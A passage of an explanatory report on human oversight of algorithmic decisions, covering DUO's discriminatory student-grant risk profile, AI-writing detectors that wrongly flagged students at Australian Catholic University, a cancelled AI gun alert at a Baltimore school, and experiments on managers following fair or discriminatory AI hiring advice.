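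One likely reason is that staff counted distance a second time. Students registered in the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but their chance of a visit was 8.3 times the average. Algorithm Audit attributes this to instructions for staff to look for students living near their parents, whose scores the profile had already raised. Leaving out student houses probably widened the gap too, because students without a migration background are overrepresented in them, according to research cited by PwC.

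Selective adherence could also have contributed. In 2014, staff selected students with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as students of Dutch origin within the high-risk group, but only 1.8 times as often within the low-risk group. Officials would produce this pattern if they found a high score more convincing for a student with a migration background, but the instructions could also have produced it. In 2019, by contrast, the gap was larger in the low-risk group, though staff selected only about 60 students from that group. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials' prejudice caused the disparity, but it did not investigate how the disparity arose.

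In 2014, about 60% of home visits to students with a non-European background led to a finding of misuse, compared with 17% of visits to other students. Because students with a non-European background were also selected for visits more often, findings of misuse were about 22 times as common among them as among other students. By 2019, the shares of visits that led to a finding were closer, at 51% and 32%.

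These rates have several possible explanations. The selected students with a non-European background may have misused the grant more often, or staff may have sent inspectors to other students on weaker grounds. Inspectors and DUO staff may also have judged the same evidence more harshly. PwC quotes minutes of a 2013 DUO team meeting that mention "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports. Algorithm Audit could not determine whether the visits themselves were biased.

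### Discrimination without data on origin

DUO's profile contained nothing about origin, unlike the tax authority's model in the childcare benefits scandal, which used nationality. The profile could still discriminate indirectly. Under European law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80% of whom were women.

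In DUO's profile, type of education and distance from parents acted as proxies, meaning neutral facts closely linked to a protected characteristic. In 2014, 63.3% of grant recipients in basic vocational education had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was over 40% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those at least 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset these two effects, because students with a non-European background were older on average and the profile gave older students lower scores.

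A difference in outcomes does not by itself make a rule unlawful. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, and students who live very close to their parents may well be more likely to misuse the grant. Algorithm Audit found support for some of the distance categories in random checks from 2014 and 2017, but not enough for type of education or age. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, the education minister accepted that type of education had not been a justified criterion. Computable, an IT news site, reports that the Dutch data protection authority went further, finding no objective justification for the criteria and ruling the scoring discriminatory and therefore unlawful.

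Some critics object to calling the discrimination "indirect". PwC found that officials already knew in February 2010 that the criteria mainly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the MP Ergin asked what was indirect about that. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) calls the profiling discrimination by race and by socioeconomic status. The 2010 documents show that the government had an early warning. A handover note from June 2010 included a remark that misuse was more common among minority groups, which the next version omitted. The documents do not show that officials chose the criteria to target these students, and Algorithm Audit found no evidence of deliberate discrimination.

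### Why years of human involvement did not expose it

People made every important decision after the scoring, but each saw only individual cases. An employee with one student's file could not tell that DUO was selecting students with a non-European background six times as often. A few employees handled both the selection and the final decisions, with no regular quality control. PwC could not reconstruct how they had chosen students for visits.

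In 2014, the targeted checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases, compared with 3.6% in a random sample. Staff told PwC that results like these strengthened their view that the checks were a success. The results showed that the profile and staff together were good at finding misuse, but they did not show that each criterion helped or that the selection was fair.

Selective checking also creates misleading evidence about who commits fraud. Suppose two groups of 10,000 students each contain 400 who misuse the grant. Staff visit 400 students in the first group and 100 in the second, and 40% of the visits in each group uncover misuse. The agency finds 160 cases in the first group and 40 in the second, so four out of five recorded offenders belong to the first group, although misuse is equally common in both. Staff who rely on those records will then focus even more on the first group.

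DUO's profile did not learn from past cases, but its staff could, and PwC warns that manual selection therefore risked confirming itself. Algorithm Audit calls the result a magnifying-glass effect and considers it the main reason so many findings of misuse concerned students with a non-European background. This is only part of the explanation, because extra visits produce more findings but do not explain why each visit to these students was more likely to result in a finding of misuse.

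When the childcare benefits scandal prompted questions about DUO, officials mostly checked whether its profiling used nationality or other data on origin. They found that it did not, and the ministry concluded in 2017 that there could be no discrimination. In 2022 the minister asked DUO a broader question, and DUO replied that it saw no signs of a problem but found it hard to judge whether it was biased. It suggested an outside investigation, which did not take place.

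Objections did not expose the pattern either. DUO upheld them equally often for every group, but objections mainly dealt with whether the student lived at the address, not why DUO had picked that student. Lawyers twice challenged the selection criteria in court and lost. Journalists exposed the problem in June 2023 by asking lawyers about their clients. Of 376 students the lawyers had defended against DUO, 367 had a migration background.

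DUO could have looked for disparities earlier, even without individual data on origin. Holstege and colleagues used software to sort 214,599 students from 2014 into groups without using data on their origin. In one group, half of the students had high-risk scores, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In the group with the fewest high-risk scores, these figures were 3% and 10%. The software used the same three facts as the profile, so the groups largely reproduced DUO's own scoring table. The link to origin came from Statistics Netherlands totals, which DUO could probably have requested years earlier.

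### Random checks as an alternative

Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm* reports that when the news broke, the minister ordered DUO to use only random checks for the time being. Random selection gives every student the same chance of a visit and reveals how common misuse is in groups that staff would otherwise ignore. But it finds far fewer cases per visit. At a misuse rate of 3.6%, DUO would have needed about 34,000 random visits to find the 1,240 cases it found in 2014. Over 96% of the students visited would have done nothing wrong, compared with 56% of those visited that year.

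An agency can instead keep targeted checks and set aside some visits for a random sample as a control. DUO had such samples, but it used them to estimate total misuse, not to test the profile. They were also too small to compare students by origin, with 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and about 25 cases of misuse in total. By a rough calculation, a random sample of 2,600 would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the misuse rate were, say, 6% among students with a non-European background and 3% among everyone else. That is fewer visits than DUO made in 2014 alone. But a random sample would not correct for inspectors who judged some students more harshly than others.

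### Repaying 10,000 students

The minister and the head of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024. That November, the government decided to reverse every financial penalty that had resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) reports repayments of €47 million to 10,000 students, or about €4,700 each. Administration costs another €14 million, for a total of €61 million.

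The money also goes to students who did misuse the grant. *Studiefinanciering* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026), the education minister's April letter to parliament, explains that this is because DUO based its decisions on unlawfully obtained information. But more than half of DUO's roughly 24,000 visits up to 2022 probably led to no penalty, so those students have nothing to reclaim, even if an inspector searched their room for no good reason. The minister acknowledges that students may have suffered other financial and personal harm.

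DUO began making repayments under this decision in September 2025, and in April 2026 it was still working with the ministry on a new way of checking. If DUO returns to risk profiles, Algorithm Audit recommends that it first justify the criteria more fully and avoid using the same criterion at more than one step. Algorithm Audit also prefers two risk categories, high and low, because the random samples did not support DUO's six.

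## Students wrongly flagged by cheating detectors and a gun alarm

Lecturers who suspect that AI wrote an essay often have little evidence beyond the essay itself, unlike the inspectors who could visit a Dutch student's address to check where the student lived. Many universities therefore gave staff AI-writing detectors, which score text on stylistic patterns typical of machine writing. Turnitin added one to its popular plagiarism checker in April 2023. Australian Catholic University (ACU, 2023) told staff in a notice that lecturers would see the detector's percentage but students would not.

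### Misconduct referrals at Australian Catholic University

ACU had nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents cited in Bergin's *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (2025), an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC. Tania Broadley, ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said that the university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the breaches it confirmed involved AI.

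The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, the other 600 could have produced at most 600 confirmed breaches. If AI accounted for half of all confirmed breaches, there were then at most 1,200 in total. With 1,500 referrals dismissed, that leaves roughly 3,300 or more with neither outcome. Either the internal figures were too high, as Broadley says, or many AI referrals ended otherwise, such as in a finding of a different offence. ACU would not comment on how many students it had wrongly accused. The dismissal rate is a poor guide to that number, because ACU may have dismissed cases against students who had used AI and found others guilty who had not.

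ACU and its students also disagree about the evidence. Broadley said the university immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's detector. Emails and documents obtained by ABC indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone, although Turnitin's website warned universities not to penalise anyone on that basis. The detector rated one paramedic student's essay 84% AI-written. When the student asked for further evidence, they received the same essay without the highlighting. Accusing a student because of a score, without seeking other evidence, is a clear case of automation bias. But Bergin's interviews are not enough to establish how often that happened, since some lecturers may have been suspicious before they checked the score.

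### Students who had to prove their innocence

ACU's academic integrity officers asked students for their handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use. The paramedic student handed over dozens of pages. The student told Bergin that the university had no power to search anyone's browser, but when the alternative is paying to repeat a unit, "you just do what they want". Broadley says that ACU no longer makes such requests.

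Making accused students prove that they wrote their own work is unfair to those who work with few notes, because they have little to show even if they wrote every word. Houston's teachers had a similar problem because they could not check the scores that threatened their jobs, though they at least knew a score existed before anyone accused them of anything.

The students Bergin interviewed said ACU notified them at the end of the semester, gave them little time to respond and then took months to clear them. Madeleine, a 22-year-old nursing student, waited six months with "results withheld" on her transcript, and believes this contributed to her missing out on a graduate position. ACU told another student that ten weeks was within the time allowed, citing the number of referrals and a staff shortage. Broadley accepted that investigations "were not always as timely as they should have been"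 and expressed regret. These students successfully contested the accusations, but too late to undo some of the harm. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* suggests that being investigated can itself cause serious harm.

### How many flagged students are innocent

Even if a detector has a low error rate, many of the students it flags can be innocent when few students cheat. Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 500. The detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It correctly flags 400 essays and wrongly flags 190, so about a third of the 590 flagged essays are by innocent students.

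In general, let $p$ be the share of essays that AI wrote, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of human-written essays that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{innocent share of flags} = \frac{(1-p)f}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

With the same detector, the result depends heavily on how common cheating is:

| AI-written essays per 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Innocent share of flags |
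|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 198 | 71% |
| 500 | 400 | 190 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 160 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 2% |

A lecturer who knows only that the detector is "98% accurate on human writing" cannot tell which row applies. Turnitin's regional director argues that heavy, inappropriate AI use is still a minority behaviour (Borek, 2026, *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem*). If so, false flags make up a larger share of all flags than they would if most students cheated.

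An innocent student has a 2% risk of a false flag on each essay, however many other students cheat. For a student who submits 24 essays over a degree, the chance of at least one false flag would be 38% if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing once is likely to do so again. In that case fewer students would get a false flag, but some would get several.

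### Better detectors, and edited text

Recent tests suggest that the best detectors now wrongly flag far fewer than 2% of human-written texts. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used GPTZero to check the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have influenced them. Contrary to earlier research on detectors, they also found no sign of a higher false-flag rate for international applicants. In a test for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and another detector, Pangram, correctly classified all 200 human-written texts and all 200 AI-written ones. Even with no errors in 200 human-written texts, the true false-flag rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean some 140 false flags in the example above. Neither study tested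 Turnitin's detector, so the results do not show how well ACU's worked in 2024.

Detectors have more trouble with text that a person wrote and AI then polished. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested GPTZero and Pangram on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model rewrote the abstracts to improve the prose, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of them, depending on the detector and the period. Karr and colleagues then put AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, and the detectors caught no more than about 4%. If every AI user in the example used a humanizer, the detector would raise only 20 true flags and 190 false ones.

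Karr and colleagues conclude that a score should never be the only evidence of misconduct, which is well founded. They also conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion, but this depends on a university's rules. The rewriting they tested went beyond correcting grammar, and ACU, for example, prohibits the unauthorised use of AI, paraphrasing and translation tools. They also tested published abstracts rather than student essays.

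### After the detector

ACU switched off Turnitin's AI indicator on 17 March 2025, officially as a pilot. Lecturers can still report suspected AI use but need "appropriate supporting evidence", according to a notice from Australian Catholic University (2025). Bergin reports that the university had found the tool ineffective and had known about problems with it for more than a year. CAQA's *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, a consultancy's blog post, lists concerns about the tool's reliability, its failure to detect some AI text and its lack of transparency to students.

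Students can still be falsely accused after a university drops the software, because lecturers have suspicions of their own. After ACU dropped the tool, one student complained online of being accused over how they had written a patient's heart rate, and asked how else anyone could write it. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge whether essays were AI-written. GPTZero classed about half of the essays as AI-written, but it classed as human about a third of those the officers thought more likely to be AI-written than not. By a rough calculation, if the officers read the 10,000 essays in the example, about nine in ten of the essays they suspected would be by innocent students. Lecturers would presumably want to be surer before accusing anyone than the officers had to be when filling in a rating scale, but the finding is still a reason not to treat a lecturer's impression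 as independent confirmation of a flag.

According to CAQA, regulators and ombuds services now warn that detector scores are not evidence and that universities risk procedural unfairness when they rely on them alone. Mashabane (2026) reports in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* that some South African universities have stopped using detectors and that many others refuse to treat them as conclusive. At a University of Melbourne hearing described by the student union, UMSU, a staff member told the accused student that they both knew how unreliable the technology was. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

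Alternatives to detectors need safeguards too. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of procedures at all 140 British universities, found that they increasingly rely on students' declarations, admissions and vivas (oral examinations). Unlike a detector, a viva can test whether students understand what they submitted. But an admission from a student who fears months of delay is weak evidence. The University of Sydney avoids part of the problem by allowing AI in some assessments. Danny Liu, a professor there who helped design the policy, told Bergin that the aim is to verify "whether a student is learning, not whether they're cheating".

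### The cancelled alarm at Kenwood High School

Armed police came to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though officials had correctly dismissed an AI gun alert within two minutes. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside with friends after football practice and eating crisps. Omnilert, a system that scans images from more than 7,000 of the county's school cameras for guns, flagged him as possibly holding one.

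Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at the software's flags first and forward some of them. The district's safety staff then either validate an alert, in which case they notify the police, or cancel it. Principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), which gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
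|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed their guns at the students, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon.

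The state's inspector general for education investigated why the principal had acted on a cancelled alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation, which came in a separate text. The principal noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds.

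At ACU, staff allegedly failed to look beyond the score. The Kenwood principal looked at the underlying evidence but did not know that better-placed colleagues had already rejected it. Catching an error protects people only if the correction reaches everyone who can act on the original alert. At Kenwood, that meant 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police. The earlier calculation about review left out this step because it treated catching an error as correcting it.

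The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. The district also said the technology had worked as intended. After the students sued in November 2026, the company apologised to them but defended sending anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, saying "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome" (WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026)).

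That approach produces many false alarms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. Out of 10,000 initial flags, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require a call to the police. The students' lawsuit describes this as a false positive rate above 99%, which overstates the problem because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that merited a closer look. As with essays, the main reason for the false alarms is the low base rate, since very few people on a school camera are carrying a gun. Making the software less sensitive would reduce the alerts but could also miss real guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging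 that it failed to detect the attacker's handgun.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and not a person's race. That does not rule out bias, because DUO's formula also left out origin and still gave high scores to some groups far more often than others. A proper test would compare false alarms between groups of students. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which examining the software could not answer.

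WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the district retrained all administrators in November 2025 and promised to adopt the inspector general's recommendations. These included training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages. Switching to the app is probably more useful than the training, provided the app shows a cancellation alongside the image, because a principal who believes a student has a gun may not remember to look for a second message. The inspector general could not confirm that earlier training had taken place because the district supplied no attendance records.

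The four students want damages and a court order barring the county from using the system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. On its *Omnilert* page, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends automatically logging every cancellation in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers. At Kenwood, the alert had been cancelled 11 minutes before dispatchers sent officers.

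## Public managers given AI advice on hiring and on assigning work

Public bodies also use AI recommendations on their own staff, to help decide whom to hire and who should handle which case. Managers usually have more time for these decisions than a principal who has just received a gun alert, and they can compare people before choosing, but they do not necessarily use the advice well. In a large European experiment, professionals choosing job applicants did about as well as chance, and did no better with an AI that could have improved their choices.

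### One fair AI and one discriminatory AI

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on human oversight to stop AI from discriminating in areas such as recruitment. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people can do this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). It recruited them from business panels, so the results are only indirect evidence about public managers.

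The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, and decided how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict these results from an applicant's age, education, income and "interview score", which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The fair AI used only this information, while the discriminatory AI also used gender and nationality, and gave better grades to men and Germans.

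Human resources professionals chose whom to hire for the adding task, and bankers chose whom to lend to. Each made 12 choices, always between two applicants, who usually differed in gender or nationality. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the discriminatory AI's. Those who saw grades read in the instructions which kind of AI they had and that they could ignore it. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose performed well.

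### Why 55% is close to chance

Even when the AI most strongly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Since there were two applicants, someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have agreed with it 50% of the time. If people follow the AI in a share $s$ of their choices and toss a coin in the rest, then

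$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.55$$

which gives $s = 0.10$. On this reckoning, the professionals followed the AI's strongest recommendations in about one choice in ten. The true figure may be lower, because they and the AI preferred some of the same qualities and would sometimes have agreed anyway. But the AI did have some influence. Its grades still affected choices after Gaudeul and colleagues allowed for the applicants' characteristics.

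The Centre's summaries give different impressions of this result. *Fair decision-making* (2024), by the Centre's policy design unit, EU Policy Lab, reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one, and warns that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination.

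Both descriptions can be right, because advice that people rarely follow can still change the overall outcome if it always favors the same group. Suppose that professionals choosing between a man and a woman pick the woman in 52 out of 100 cases without advice, and that an AI then recommends the man every time. If they follow the AI in 10 cases and decide as before in the other 90, they pick the woman about 47 times, so a slight preference for women becomes a slight preference for men.

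Without AI advice, the professionals in the experiment tended to favour women and Germans. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men and became less likely to choose Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but German professionals still preferred German applicants. Because the experiment included a comparison without AI advice, these differences show that the AI influenced who got the job or the loan.

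In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues attribute the low rate of agreement to algorithm aversion. The experiment cannot establish that, because nobody received the same advice from a person.

The paper also concludes that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Professionals who had said they preferred women, for example, chose more women. But these preferences affected choices about as strongly when there was no AI. Ordinary discrimination could therefore explain the pattern without selective adherence to the advice, as in the Dutch experiment with teachers' names.

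Another danger, identified by the economist Khan, is that even an unbiased AI can in theory help a biased manager discriminate more consistently. Suppose a manager hires a man unless the woman is better by at least 2 points, and a woman who would score 7 is competing with a man who would score 6. An accurate AI shows the manager a gap of 1, so the manager always hires the man. Without the AI, the manager might misjudge the two as 8 and 5, and hire the woman. The experiment found no sign that AI advice strengthened the effect of people's preferences in this way.

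### Performance, fairness and the employer's interests

The professionals would have chosen better applicants by simply following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues report these averages, in correct sums for hiring and in points repaid on a 100-point loan for lending:

| Decision and type of AI | Chosen without AI | Chosen with AI | Recommended by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, discriminatory AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
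| Hiring, fair AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Lending, discriminatory AI | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |

The AI's advantage may be smaller in practice because it had learned from the same 528 people the professionals were judging, and the researchers did not test it on a separate group. The rewards for following it were also small. By always following the discriminatory AI, a human resources professional would have earned about 84 cents more in the experiment, and a banker about 43 cents more. People might take advice more seriously when a bad hire could cause problems for years.

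The discriminatory AI's recommendations outperformed the fair AI's, so a manager judged only on results would have had reason to prefer it. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals who volunteered from the experiment and found that they generally put their employer's interests and instructions before their own view of fairness. One German interviewee said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." When asked about a possibly discriminatory recommendation, some said it depended on company policy. Most did not know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI.

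Such a small group of volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are. But the interviews suggest that an employer cannot rely on staff to resist a discriminatory recommendation if its targets reward them for accepting it. A public body has a legal duty to treat people equally, but a manager under pressure to fill posts quickly could still feel a similar conflict.

The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether earlier AI-supported decisions had turned out well. They thought people were better than AI at judging soft qualities, such as how a candidate came across in an interview. One bank employee said they could depart from a recommendation if they had a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer.

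Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations review overrides for bias and monitor the outcomes of all AI-supported decisions. Monitoring all outcomes is more important, because if an employer examines only overrides, staff can most easily avoid questions by accepting the AI's choice, and nobody checks the discriminatory recommendations they accept.

Asking staff how much they rely on the AI would not be an adequate way to measure how often they follow it. In the experiment, how much the professionals said they relied on the AI did not predict how often they followed it. Professionals given the discriminatory AI also rated it about as fair as others rated the fair one, even though the instructions had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

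### When a better AI means less effort

An earlier experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), found the opposite problem. Recruiters with a better AI assessed applicants less accurately than recruiters with a worse one. The 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided which applicants to interview. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. The résumés drew on an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua could check each decision against a real test result.

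Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to accept its choice automatically. They also got better at working with it over time. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. They improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was very good.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which recruiters check the AI's advice only when the gain is worth the effort. Suppose careful checking always reveals the right answer, but a recruiter finds it worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 15 percentage points. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, checking adds 30 points, so the recruiter checks every résumé and makes no mistakes. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, checking adds only 10 points, so the recruiter accepts every recommendation and gets 10% of the decisions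 wrong.

The result depends on how good people are at checking. If careful reading gave the right answer only 75% of the time, the recruiter would do better to accept the recommendations of the AI that is right 90% of the time. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose about as well as chance, so more effort might not have helped them much. They also relied on the AI far less than Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, perhaps because they got no feedback on its accuracy, while the recruiters knew the quality of theirs.

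An employer could respond by deliberately choosing a weaker AI, which Dell'Acqua suggests may sometimes maximise joint performance. That choice would be hard to justify to an applicant whom the weaker AI had misjudged. A more defensible option is to keep the better AI and make sure someone still assesses each applicant properly.

### Averaging a manager's judgment with an AI's

Ensembling does this by having a manager and an AI assess the same candidate separately and then averaging their scores. Suppose a candidate deserves 7 out of 10, and that the manager gives 5 and the AI gives 8. The average is 6.5, which is closer to 7 than either score. The manager's error was −2 and the AI's was +1, and averaging the scores also averages the errors:

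$$\text{error of the average} = \frac{\text{manager's error} + \text{AI's error}}{2} = \frac{-2 + 1}{2} = -0.5$$

If the manager had given 5 and the AI 6, the average of 5.5 would have been better than the manager's score but worse than the AI's. Over many candidates, averaging is most useful when the manager and the AI make different mistakes. If each has a typical random error of 2 points, the average has a typical error of about 1.4 points when their errors are unrelated, but about 1.9 when their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

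*Human-AI Ensembles* (2023) argues that combining human and AI judgments can be worthwhile even when neither the person nor the AI is clearly more accurate, and when neither is accurate enough alone. Many management decisions meet these conditions. An organisation that cannot tell which parts of a decision to leave to the AI can still have both the person and the AI judge the whole decision.

The same arithmetic applies to bias against a group. Suppose the manager scores minority candidates 1 point lower than equally good majority candidates:

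| Manager's bias | AI's bias | Bias of the average |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The average is less biased than either judge only if their biases run in opposite directions and the larger bias is less than three times the smaller. If both are biased against the same group, the average falls between them, and using the less biased judge alone would be fairer. If the two biases are identical, averaging does not reduce them. This could easily happen with an AI trained to imitate the managers' past ratings, because it would learn their prejudices along with their expertise.

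In *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making*, Keppeler, Borchert and colleagues (2025) studied public hiring by comparing managers' and an AI's assessments of the profiles of 695 real job candidates who differed in gender and ethnicity. The results suggested that combining the assessments could reduce ethnic bias. This analysis was exploratory, so it is better treated as a reason for further trials than as proof that combining assessments makes hiring fair. The journal later published a correction to the article.

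Keppeler and colleagues also ran a survey experiment to test whether managers would accept such a system. The 538 public managers each responded to four cases and gave equal weight to advice from an AI and from a person. Because the experiment compared the same advice from each source, the result is evidence against both a general aversion to AI and a special deference to it.

When Keppeler and colleagues reminded managers that hiring discrimination is unlawful, the managers may have given the AI's advice more weight than the human's. That would make hiring fairer only if the AI was less biased than the human adviser. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not rate a discriminatory AI as less fair than a fair one, even when given a description of how it worked. A reminder about the law could therefore lead well-meaning managers to rely on a biased system, unless the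 employer has tested it first.

The two assessments must also be made independently. Suppose the manager who would have given 5 sees the AI's 8 first and moves halfway, to 6.5. Averaging that with the 8 gives 7.25, and the AI accounts for three-quarters of the final score instead of half. This brings the score closer to the 7 the candidate deserved, but it would do harm if the AI were the worse judge. The Greek teachers' marks suggest an influence of this size is realistic.

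Even when the manager and the AI score a candidate separately, the average can be hard to explain to that candidate. Someone rejected with 6.5 when the cut-off was 7 could receive the manager's reasons for a 5 or the AI's reasons for an 8, but neither would explain the result. Averaging also hides large gaps between the scores, and an employer could treat a 3-point gap as a reason to look at the candidate again.

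### AI in school district hiring

Ensembling requires a person to assess every candidate, but many employers adopt AI to avoid reading every application. A survey by the EdWeek Research Center suggested that more than half of American school districts used AI tools at some point when hiring teachers (Education Week, 2026). Their uses ranged from screening applications to helping write interview questions, so the share of districts where AI influences who gets an interview is probably lower.

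Golf School District 67 in Morton Grove, Illinois, used Google's Gemini to build a tool that analyses teachers' applications and suggests interview questions. Education Week reports that David Norman, a middle school principal there, said his school had successfully used it to hire several staff that year. This suggests the tool is convenient, but a school cannot tell from its hires alone whether it overlooked better applicants.

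Human review has the same blind spot if an AI decides which applications people read. Suppose a district receives 200 applications and a principal reads only the 20 that the AI ranks highest. The principal can reject a weak candidate but can't choose a strong one ranked 21st, because they never see that application. This resembles the errors of omission in the cockpit studies. The district could estimate how many good candidates it was missing by having staff read a random sample of the low-ranked applications without seeing the AI's ranking.

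Applicants are in a poor position to correct such mistakes. Sparks (2026) reports in *AI Is Changing Teacher Hiring. Here's How* that most teachers looking for jobs did not know that districts were increasingly using AI. Supporters told Sparks that the systems could speed up hiring and match teachers to schools better, which would help where classes lack a teacher. But a rejected teacher who does not know that an AI read the application has no reason to ask whether it missed a qualification.

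Districts can also save time with AI without having it assess anyone. *District HR leaders* (Merod, 2026) describes how Fairfax County Public Schools in Virginia used AI to write a program that sorted records for more than 40,000 employees that had been scattered across several systems. William Solomon, the district's chief human resources officer, said this freed staff for more strategic work. A sorting mistake can still cause trouble for an employee, but staff can compare the output with the original file. They can't check a hiring recommendation this way, because no file shows which applicant would have been the best teacher.

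### Assigning cases in Peru

In 2023, Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested using an algorithm instead of managers to assign work in the unit that penalises firms for breaking environmental rules. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, found that replacing managers' assignments with the algorithm's reduced the share of cases completed on time by about 5 percentage points.

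The agency had a large backlog and had hired dozens of temporary legal analysts to clear it. Each case required up to three formal documents. A case expired if the agency did not finish it within nine months of notifying the firm of the charges, or twelve months with an extension. Team leaders had previously assigned cases as they saw fit, which often produced uneven workloads.

The algorithm used each case's complexity, its legal deadline and the number of days each stage should take. It then tried to fit as much work as possible into the analysts' available time while balancing their workloads. The agency generated a hundred possible allocations and chose the one with the highest projected output. The researchers randomly decided which analysts would keep the algorithm's list. For the others, they erased the list and had managers assign the cases.

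| | Managers assigned cases | Algorithm assigned cases |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 39 | 56 |
| Cases | 572 | 833 |
| Completed by 31 December 2023 | 44.1% | 37.8% |
| How much likelier experienced analysts were to get a complex case | 15.3 points | 3.0 points |

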